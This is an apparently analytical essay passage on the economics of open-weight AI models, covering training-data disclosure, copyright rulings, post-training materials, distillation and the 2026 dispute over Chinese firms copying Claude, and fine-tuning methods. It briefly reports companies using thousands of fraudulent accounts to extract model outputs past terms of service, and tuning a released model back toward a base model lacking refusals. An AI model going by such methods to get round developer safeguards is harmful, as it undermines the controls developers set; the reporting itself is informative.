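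Ai2 also scored each page for quality and repeated the best ones up to seven times, which worked better than using every acceptable page once. It repeated some code and mathematics too, so those in the table add up to more training tokens than Ai2 had available.

The order of the training data also matters. After pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, a stage called "midtraining", and then on another 100 billion that included very long documents. Ai2 saved question-and-answer data for these later stages because there was too little of it to matter earlier. Using it earlier would also have made other sources hard to compare, because it raises test scores so much.

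More than half of the midtraining data was synthetic, meaning a language model had written or rewritten it. For example, Ai2 had one model turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and another write reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages.

### Why a competitor gains more than a user

Training data mainly helps firms that train their own models, which is expensive. Ai2 trained a base model for about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and estimates that the whole run, including post-training, cost about $2.75 million.

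A competing developer will pay for a training run anyway, and the recipe helps it spend that money well. Ai2 considered 25 sources of mathematical data for midtraining and tested them in 80 short runs before choosing five. A standard run covered 10 billion tokens, so 80 would total 800 billion, eight times the length of the midtraining stage. A developer that knows which five sources Ai2 chose can skip those runs.

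A competitor may not need a dataset if it has the instructions for making it. Other researchers had made a good mathematics dataset by rewriting web pages with Meta's Llama, but Llama's licence restricted the use of the result. Ai2 ran their published prompt with Alibaba's Qwen3 instead. In short trials, Ai2's version raised scores on a mathematics test by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, though it also contained more text. The same approach worked less well for code, where Ai2's version raised scores by 5.0 points and the original by 10.3.

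Recipes also stay useful for longer than weights. Meta could open Muse Spark's weights once it had Muse Wonder to sell, but a developer can reuse a good filter or dataset in its next model. Ai2 reused all the mathematics data from Olmo 2's midtraining in Olmo 3, with some extra filtering.

The profit forgone in the release condition must therefore include future sales lost to competitors that use the published recipe to build better models. This loss may be most of the cost of releasing a recipe, even though the developer would never have sold the recipe itself. The loss is limited for weights, because they mainly let people run and adapt a model that will soon be out of date.

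### Fewer downloads of models with public data

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measures how the availability of training data has changed among the models people download. It uses Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, counting at most one download of a model per user per day.

Hired annotators then looked up the details of 2,875 models drawn from the 200 most downloaded each week. These models accounted for about half of all downloads.

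| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named and public | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Named but not public | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The remaining downloads were of models with only a general description of their data. Longpre and colleagues give the 2025 figure for public data as 39% in their text, and conclude that open-weight models overtook truly open source ones that year. That conclusion is slightly overstated, because a model with public data may still lack the training code that the open source definition requires.

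The table's percentages are weighted by downloads, so they don't show that half the developers who used to publish their data have stopped. The percentages also fall whenever users move to a type of model whose developers were always more secretive, as happened here. Up to 2022, 76.8% of downloads were of text encoders, small models such as Google's BERT that classify or search text. By 2025, encoders had fallen to 32.8%, while models that generate text had become much more popular.

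To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that models with public training data account for 90% of encoder downloads and 30% of all others, and that these rates stay constant. The shift away from encoders would then cut the overall share from 76% to 50% without any developer changing its behaviour. This drop is about two-thirds as large as the one Longpre and colleagues found.

The annotators judged an adapted model only by the data used to adapt it. If someone compressed BERT to run on a smaller machine and added no data, the result counted as "not disclosed", although BERT's own data is public. Compressed models rose from nothing to 12.2% of downloads, so this rule could explain up to about 12 points of the 33-point rise in non-disclosure. But the rule can also understate non-disclosure, because a version of Llama tuned on public conversations counts as having public data even though Meta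 has never released Llama's original training corpus.

Comparing models from the same developer is a better way to detect whether developers changed their behavior, and some clearly became more secretive. Google used public data for BERT and T5 but has not published the corpus for Gemma. Meta listed the first Llama's data sources and their proportions in its February 2023 paper, but five months later it described Llama 2's data only as a new mix of publicly available data. Developers and users both changed, and the download figures don't measure how much each contributed.

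### Copyright

The first Llama paper also shows why a developer might regret naming its sources. Its list of training data included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and a group of authors cited the list when they sued Meta in July 2023. The Llama 2 paper, which didn't name its sources, came out 11 days later, so the lawsuit can hardly have caused the omission, but Meta's lawyers may well have foreseen the risk.

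American courts have since made the origin of the data especially important. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. But the defence did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided the authors' case against Meta largely in Meta's favour. But he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal, and that these authors had failed to present the right evidence of harm to the market for their books.

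Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer can be liable for downloading a book from a pirate site even if it would have been safe buying the same book. Outsiders usually can't learn how the developer got the book by using the model, but a detailed account of the data would show it. Copyright therefore gives developers a reason to hide where they got their data as well as the text itself. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that many open-weight models allegedly contain large amounts of illegal material.

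In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a model's weights can count as copies of its training data. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image model, was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, publishing weights could be legally risky too, and copyright would no longer explain why some developers publish weights but withhold training data.

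### Contracts, privacy and the cost of cleaning

Some developers pay for data. Reddit, for example, agreed in 2024 to sell Google access to its posts. A supplier that hopes to sell the same archive to several developers has a strong reason to forbid the first one from publishing it. But such contracts give developers no reason to keep quiet about material from the open web, which made up three-quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

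Licences on synthetic data can cause similar problems. Ai2 ran into them with the dataset made by Llama and solved them by generating new data with a model that had more permissive terms.

Privacy is a more general concern, since any large crawl collects some personal information. Ai2 used language models to screen its academic PDFs for documents never meant for the public, such as bank statements, and removed 4.9% of the PDFs. It kept conference papers even though they include their authors' names and employers.

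Removing personal details from training data is worthwhile even if the data stays secret, because a model can memorise those details and repeat them. A developer that has removed them thoroughly has less reason to fear publishing the data. Publication still carries a risk, because people who later ask for their data to be removed cannot make everyone who downloaded a copy delete it.

The Swiss universities behind Apertus reduced this problem by publishing scripts that rebuild the training set from existing public datasets. They also respected requests from website owners who did not want AI companies to use their pages. When they collected the data in January 2025, they applied the owners' current preferences to pages that others had crawled years earlier.

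The effort of preparing data for release is a weak excuse for a large company to withhold it. Ai2, with about 200 staff, published its raw data, the exact training mixtures and the software for making them. Alibaba and Meta have the resources to do the same.

### What would stay secret without copyright risk

The wish to keep information from competitors is the hardest reason to document because few firms admit to it, but there are two good signs that it matters a great deal.

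Most open-weight developers keep their data-processing code private along with their training data. Fear of copyright lawsuits does not fully explain this, because a deduplication program and a formula for repeating the best web pages contain no text from the training data. A firm that feared only lawsuits could publish both and withhold its list of books.

Nvidia has published much of the training data for its Nemotron models, even though it faces the same American copyright law as Meta and also uses web data. The obvious difference between the two companies is that Nvidia's income comes from chips. Nvidia still withholds some data, and copyright and contracts may well be the reason.

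If copyright risk vanished, developers would probably name more of their sources, and some would release more text. Contracts would matter less, since nobody would need to pay to use pages that are already public, though owners of private archives could still sell access. Privacy would be as much of a problem as before.

Even if copyright law changed, developers would keep most of the pretraining recipe closed. Common Crawl is free to everyone, so the raw text gives a developer little advantage over its competitors. The advantage comes from knowing which one in eighty documents to keep.

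### Who publishes data, and who pays for it

*OLMo* (2024) introduced the first fully open language models from Ai2, a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014 and that still gets much of its money from one of his funds. Most developers at the time released only weights and inference code, but Ai2 also released the exact datasets, training logs and intermediate checkpoints.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has since committed $75 million to Ai2's open models for science, and Nvidia another $77 million. Over the project's five years, that is about $30 million a year. For-profit developers spend billions a year on computing, as GeekWire reported when Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March 2026. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi then joined Microsoft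 along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who led both Olmo and the NSF project, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*.

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website lists the telecoms company Swisscom as a strategic partner. Neither the Swiss institutions nor Ai2 depends on selling models, so they have little income to lose by helping other developers. Nvidia publishes data for a commercial reason, but it too earns its money elsewhere. All three fit the argument that firms open what is not core to their business.

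At moderate sizes, a model with public data can be nearly as good as one without. Ettinger and colleagues compared the last version of Olmo 3 with Alibaba's Qwen 3 at the same size and with the larger first version of Apertus:

| Test | Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Apertus, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 96.2 | 95.4 | 36.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 9.7 |
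| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 27.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 26.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 30.9 | 30.7 | 33.6 |

Olmo came close to Qwen with about a sixth of the training tokens, so public data did not prevent it from being competitive. Part of Apertus's deficit in mathematics and programming comes from its lack of reasoning rather than its data, since the other two models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and this version of Apertus did not. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added reasoning, image input and audio input. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has passed four million downloads but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness.

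Since then, the leading open-weight developers have moved to much larger models. Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3. No fully open developer has released a model near that size, and Ai2 is unlikely to be the first because of its budget.

Ai2 also prepared Olmo 3's training data with models whose developers keep their own data secret. It used Qwen models to write mathematics and reading questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rewrite Reddit threads, and Google's Gemma to find personal information. Anyone can inspect the text these models produced, but outsiders cannot trace what the models were trained on.

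Nvidia's published datasets have been useful to Ai2 too. Ai2 tested five synthetic parts of a Nemotron web dataset and found that one, a set of varied questions and answers, improved its models. It took 5 billion tokens from this part and rejected the other four, which did worse than ordinary web text. A company selling its own models would want to avoid giving another developer this kind of help.

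### Research that needs the data

In a 2024 experiment on memory, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inserted passages describing invented facts into Olmo's training data. Each time the model was trained on a fact, it became more likely to state it correctly, but this gain faded as training continued on other text. The model forgot faster when a passage had been repeated word for word than when it had been paraphrased. If a fact is rare on the web, a model may therefore forget it before it appears in training again.

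The Apertus researchers studied how to prevent memorisation, using a training method that leaves out some of the tokens the model would otherwise learn to predict. This makes it hard for the model to memorise any passage. Even after training on a text 128 times, the model did not reproduce it word for word. If courts come to treat memorised text as a copy, developers who want to publish weights will have a strong reason to adopt such methods.

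Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Glenn Matlin and colleagues looked for the training text behind Olmo's social reasoning. They found that writing with a lot of dialogue and personal interaction had an outsized influence.

Public data also helps researchers test whether a new training method works. Some experiments on open-weight models appeared to show that reinforcement learning made a model better at mathematics even when the rewards were meaningless. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions in its training data, and the extra training only helped it recall the answers. Researchers cannot rule this out if the developer keeps the data secret. Ai2 therefore released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, after removing overlaps between the reinforcement learning questions and the earlier training data.

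Such experiments don't require a large model. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, along with their data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. The largest scored 56.5 on Ai2's own set of tests, almost the same as the slightly larger SmolLM3, which trained on more than twice as many tokens. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, so a university group could change the data and retrain the model.

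## The developer's own post-training, and what outputs give away

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or an agent, and most developers publish little from that stage except the finished weights.

When developers release their own models, many publish the tuned weights but keep the tuning materials private, and some also withhold the base model. The common picture of an open model as a shared base with private tuning on top roughly describes how firms adapt someone else's model.

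### What goes into a tuned model

Post-training usually begins with demonstrations, which are good answers to sample requests that the model learns to imitate. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used a team of about 40 contractors and, at this stage, about 13,000 prompts.

Raters then compare answers and pick the better one, which produces preference data. A developer can train a separate reward model on this data to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The reward model can then score millions of answers without human review.

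Reinforcement learning also needs tasks. A task is a problem with a way to check the result, such as a faulty program and the tests that a correct repair must pass. Agents also need an environment to work in, such as a copy of an online shop where the agent has to place an order.

Expert help with these materials is expensive. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade training material, told TechCrunch in October 2025 that it paid contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. At $85 an hour, a task that takes an expert ten hours to write would cost $850, and 10,000 such tasks would cost $8.5 million. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments within a year.

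The computing can cost much less. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its existing base model into R1 at $294,000. Ai2 used 224 chips for 21 days to extend the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, or about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Larger developers spend far more. xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025 as using about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Most open-weight developers withhold the demonstrations, preference data, reward models and tasks, probably because, like pretraining recipes, these would mainly help competitors. Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, lists human-written examples and collections of rankings among AI companies' trade secrets. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, also describes an April 2026 breach at Mercor in which hackers took four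 terabytes of data. Much of it could probably help to train advanced models.

### Tuned weights without the base

Several well-known releases show how developers divide up the results of training:

| Release | Base weights | Tuned weights | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Qwen3, largest size, April 2025 | Withheld at launch | Published | Withheld |
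| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Published | Published | Withheld |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Withheld | Published | Withheld |
| Olmo 3, November 2025 | Published | Published | Published |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Not in the release | Published | Described in one sentence |

The tuned weights are the only component that all of these developers published.

Moonshot released a base version and a tuned version of Kimi K2. The South China Morning Post reports that the company meant the base version for researchers and builders who want full control over fine-tuning, and the tuned version for general chat. Alibaba published base versions of most of the smaller Qwen3 models but not of the largest. Moonshot therefore had to compare its base model with the older Qwen2.5-72B, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*.

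Meta's *Muse Glimmer* calls the full-precision weights the "base model", meaning the version from which Meta made the compressed copies. The label can mislead, because these weights have already been through post-training. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the training data came from public sources, third parties and Meta's own products, and outside vendors and Meta staff curated and enriched it. Another developer could learn almost nothing from this description about how to repeat the work.

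Developers rarely explain why they withhold a base model. One concern is safety, because a base model has not learned to refuse harmful requests. A base model is also the most convenient starting point for a competitor that has its own tuning materials. In November 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect took GLM-4.5-Air, a base model Z.ai had published, and trained it for two months on 512 chips. In Prime Intellect's tests, the resulting model did better than Z.ai's own tuned version at mathematics and programming.

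A developer that withholds its base model also hides how much post-training contributed, because outsiders can't test the base and post-trained models side by side to see which abilities came from post-training.

Keeping the base model private is only a partial barrier. Soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the researcher Jack Morris trained the smaller model on ordinary web text until it behaved much like a base model again. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close the result is to the original base model.

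### DeepSeek-R1, a method without its data

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 with a paper on how it trained the model. The paper first describes an experiment called R1-Zero. Without using any demonstrations, DeepSeek gave its base model mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

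R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It began with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and trained the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness as well as reasoning. DeepSeek did not release the examples, the problems, or the training code.

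Outsiders soon found that they could not reproduce DeepSeek's results from the paper alone. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published method to Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30% on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. The team suspected that the paper left out important details. After making four changes, it reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. It published the changes in March 2025, with its code and a set of 17,000 problems, so DeepSeek's omissions had protected this part of its method for about eight weeks after R1's release.

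Hugging Face's Open R1 project collected 350,000 checked reasoning examples written by R1 and used them to train a model with seven billion parameters. The model roughly matched DeepSeek's own model of that size. The project reproduced DeepSeek's last step, in which a small model learns from a finished R1, but not the training that produced R1.

In June 2025 the OpenThoughts project improved on DeepSeek's small model. After more than 1,000 experiments on how to build the training set, its seven-billion-parameter model scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's. The project generated its examples with Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose outputs made better training data than R1's, even though QwQ-32B scored lower on tests. Outsiders may therefore be able to make better training examples than the ones a developer withholds.

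### Open recipes

Ai2 had already published a complete post-training recipe, Tulu 3, in November 2024. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released the data, the code and the tuned weights. Ai2 also reported how much each stage added to the average score of the eight-billion-parameter version:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after demonstrations | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 after preference data | 64.4 |
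| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 64.8 |
| Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 | 62.2 |

Ai2 chose the tests and checked its scores on some of them while developing the recipe. Even so, the nonprofit, with far less money than Meta, at least matched the company's tuning of its own model. This suggests that ordinary post-training for chat, mathematics and instruction following was no longer much of a secret by the end of 2024.

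Reinforcement learning added little to Tulu 3 but became much more important afterwards. With Olmo 3, Ai2 extended its published recipe to long reasoning and to its own base model. Prime Intellect released its training software and environments along with its tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air. Nvidia also publishes environments. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) lists three pieces of training infrastructure, including AgentEnv, which Moonshot released with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Software like AgentEnv gives other developers somewhere to run agents, but they still need tasks for the agents to learn from.

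These recipes rely heavily on other companies' models. To build Tulu 3's preference data, Ai2 had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answers were better. For Olmo 3, it paired answers from a large Qwen model with worse ones from a tiny Qwen model. In both cases, Ai2 replaced costly human work with outputs from models that other developers had already tuned.

### What a model's answers pass on

Distillation works because each answer a model gives is an example of the behaviour that post-training produced. A developer that trains another model on enough of these answers can reproduce some of that behaviour without the original demonstrations or raters. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner notes that large AI companies now use it routinely on their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash versions.

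Learning from a larger model can take far less computing than reinforcement learning. When Alibaba compared the two methods on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and brought the model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME, while learning from a larger Qwen model took 1,800 chip-hours and brought it to 74.4%. DeepSeek also found that Qwen2.5-32B scored higher on the test after training on examples generated by R1 (72.6%) than after reinforcement learning of its own (47.0%).

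Both companies used their own models as teachers, so they could see everything the teachers produced. Alibaba's method also used the probability the larger model gave each possible next token. An outsider who pays for an API often gets only the text.

A model's text output alone can be enough to teach another model a narrow skill. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Gemini model, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. After this training, and with an added method that lengthened its reasoning, the model solved 17 of the 30 AIME math problems, up from 8.

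Earlier, in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley got less impressive results when they trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style and barely improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

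The two findings are compatible. Qwen2.5 had learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and 1,000 examples taught it to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. The weaker models of 2023 had learned less in pretraining. Distillation therefore helps most when the student is already a strong base model, and such models are easy to find because some developers release them for free.

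Toner points out that distillation cannot copy a whole model. A developer can use it to speed up or skip some stages of training but must still carry out the rest. Copying can also be unintentional. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly.

### Hidden reasoning and restrictive terms

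Developers of closed models have a strong reason to hide their models' reasoning, because other models can learn from it. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning behind it contains hundreds of steps. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the reasoning, citing "competitive advantage", user experience and the wish to keep the full text useful for monitoring the model. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and says it does this to prevent distillation.

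Hiding the reasoning also makes a product less useful to some customers. After R1 was released with its full reasoning visible, OpenAI made the summaries for its o3-mini model more detailed. In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries, and developers who had used the full reasoning to find errors complained.

A developer that publishes weights gives up the defence of hiding the model's reasoning. The software for Muse Glimmer prints the model's reasoning by default, and users can't turn the reasoning off.

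Contracts are the other defence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. These terms bind only those who accept them, and to enforce them the developer must first notice the copying and find out who is responsible.

Open-weight licences differ on whether a model's outputs may be used to train other models. DeepSeek expressly allows distillation from R1. Meta's early Llama licences prohibited using outputs to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards Meta permitted it, on condition that the new model's name began with "Llama". By then Meta was better off if others built on its outputs and advertised their source.

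### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

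Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate training method but accuses these companies of breaking its terms and its ban on use from China to build competing models. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use, the abilities that cost the most to add in post-training.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek also used Claude in place of a reward model, having it grade answers against set criteria. Anthropic adds that distillers may use a model to write the tasks for reinforcement learning. If so, a model's outputs can replace more of post-training than just the demonstrations.

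In April the White House took up the complaint. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also conceded that the copies lack the originals' full abilities, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports.

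Anthropic next accused Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a letter to two US senators that counted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. By September Anthropic's figures were much higher. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives totals for five developers, and the daily averages follow from them:

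| Developer | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published an advisory naming six Chinese companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies consider the distillation deliberate.

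The Chinese government rejects the charge. In July, after Washington threatened sanctions, Beijing replied that American companies train their models on Chinese data (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026). In September, China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice that American developers also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

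It is hard to say how much the copying matters. The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and wants strict export controls, and they do not show how much of the material was used in training. DeepSeek made R1's small versions with 800,000 examples, so tens of millions of exchanges could be useful, although a single agent task may take many exchanges and the total may therefore amount to fewer examples. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She also credits real innovation by Chinese researchers.

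ByteDance offers some indirect evidence. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models even though this would slow progress, so the company evidently expected distillation to help. The September advisory does not name ByteDance.

Mark Zuckerberg took the opposite position to Anthropic in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August, where he defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He argued that all AI models derive from human knowledge, that open source depends on models learning from one another, and that the United States cannot lead if it restricts itself. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had by then vowed to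 crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models.

The principle that developers should be free to learn from a competitor's outputs answers only part of Anthropic's complaint, which was also about thousands of false accounts. Meta's position suits its interests too, since it had more to learn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models than they had from Meta's. But the closed developers are inconsistent, because they trained their own models on a great deal of text whose authors never agreed to this, and they now ask others not to train on their models' outputs.

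### Copying and the price of openness

Zuckerberg wrote in the same essay that competitors copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. Both claims are relevant to when a developer should release a model.

Suppose a closed model earns 5 a month until a rival matches it and 1 a month after that. Releasing the weights ends this income but adds 2 a month to the developer's other profits. Over a year, the results depend on how long the lead lasts:

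| Months until a rival catches up | Closed all year | Released at launch | Closed until matched, then released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 42 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 33 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 30 |

Staying closed all year earns a developer much more than an immediate release if its lead is six months, but less if its lead is two months. The easier copying becomes, the less a developer loses by publishing its weights.

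Waiting until a rival catches up is still the best choice in every row, so faster copying mainly leads the developer to release earlier. The advantage of waiting over an immediate release shrinks from 18 to 6, and a developer could lose the remaining 6 if a late release attracted fewer users. Distillation thus helps explain why a company might sell a model for a few months and then give it away.

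A closed developer can instead try to make copying harder. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, EconoTimes reports. If that holds, and if distillers don't turn to another company's model, the safeguards could lengthen Anthropic's lead and make staying closed more valuable again. The safeguards also required some honest customers to update their software, and Anthropic says its filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Toner warns that stricter measures against copying can create barriers to normal commercial use.

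Tasks and environments keep their value better than weights do. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that relies on copying has to copy each new generation, while a company that owns good tasks can use them to train the next model itself. Developers will therefore probably keep their tasks private, even as copying gives them less reason to keep their weights private.

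## Proprietary fine-tuning and augmentation on shared base models

A firm that downloads an open-weight model has the same files as every competitor that downloads it. To sell something different, it can train the weights further or add documents, instructions, tools and software around the model. Many firms do both, and they rarely publish the result.

These additions differ in what the firm ends up owning and how much it can keep when it switches base models. Better base models come out every few months, so a firm may have to switch often.

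### Training all the weights

In full fine-tuning, a firm continues training a model on its own material and lets every weight change. A well-documented commercial example is Composer 2, a programming model that the American company Anysphere released in March 2026 for Cursor, its code editor. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Anysphere started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. The company chose this base for its speed, its knowledge of programming, and how well it predicted the company's private code.

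Anysphere first continued pretraining the model on data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model made several attempts at each problem. The model worked in the same software that Cursor's customers use, with equivalent tools. Anysphere also penalised habits that annoy users, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished, and discouraged the model from working too long on easy requests.

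The company's private test, drawn from its engineers' own sessions with Cursor, shows how real use can differ from public tests. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, although the engineers' requests are much shorter. Competitors who download Kimi K2.5 don't get the company's records of how people use Cursor.

The firm owns the tuned weights and whatever it trained them on. It can't transfer the tuned weights to a different base model, because the training adjusted the original model's particular weights. But it can reuse the data, tasks and training code. Cursor also tried its pretraining recipe on a much smaller Qwen model, and found that better code prediction in that model led to better results after reinforcement learning.

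A developer that reuses a training recipe still has to pay for the training again. The Decoder reports in *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* that 85% of the computing budget for Composer 2.5, the next version, went to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% was Moonshot's original training, the free base model saved Anysphere only a small part of the total.

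### Adapters

Full fine-tuning needs enough memory to update every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, needs much less memory. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter.

A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a matrix of the same size as W, which the software adds to the original:

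W′ = W + BA

A and B have 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 as many as W. The adapter's rank is 16. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires more numbers.

The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, each with two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Rank-16 adapters for all 64 matrices contain 8.4 million numbers and take up about 17 megabytes, while the model itself takes up about 16 gigabytes. A software company with 50 clients could store one copy of the model and a separate adapter for each client in about 17 gigabytes, compared with about 800 gigabytes for 50 fully tuned copies.

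Whether an adapter can match full fine-tuning depends on how much the model has to learn. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 on large amounts of code and mathematics, and found that with LoRA the model usually learned less than with full fine-tuning but also forgot less of what it already knew. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab reported in September 2025 that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. An adapter may therefore be enough for a company that wants its support agent to follow a house style. Anysphere, which wanted to add a lot of programming knowledge, trained all the weights.

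An adapter is useless with any other base model, even one whose matrices are the same size, because B and A are corrections to the particular numbers in W. The firm has to train a new adapter if it switches base models, but this is usually cheap if it has kept the training examples.

Some owners of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the owner trains a private version that the customer can use only through the owner's API. The customer keeps the examples but loses the tuned version if the owner retires the underlying model.

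### Documents, instructions and tools

Retrieval gives a model new information without training it. A company splits its documents into passages and uses a small model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds their text to the prompt.

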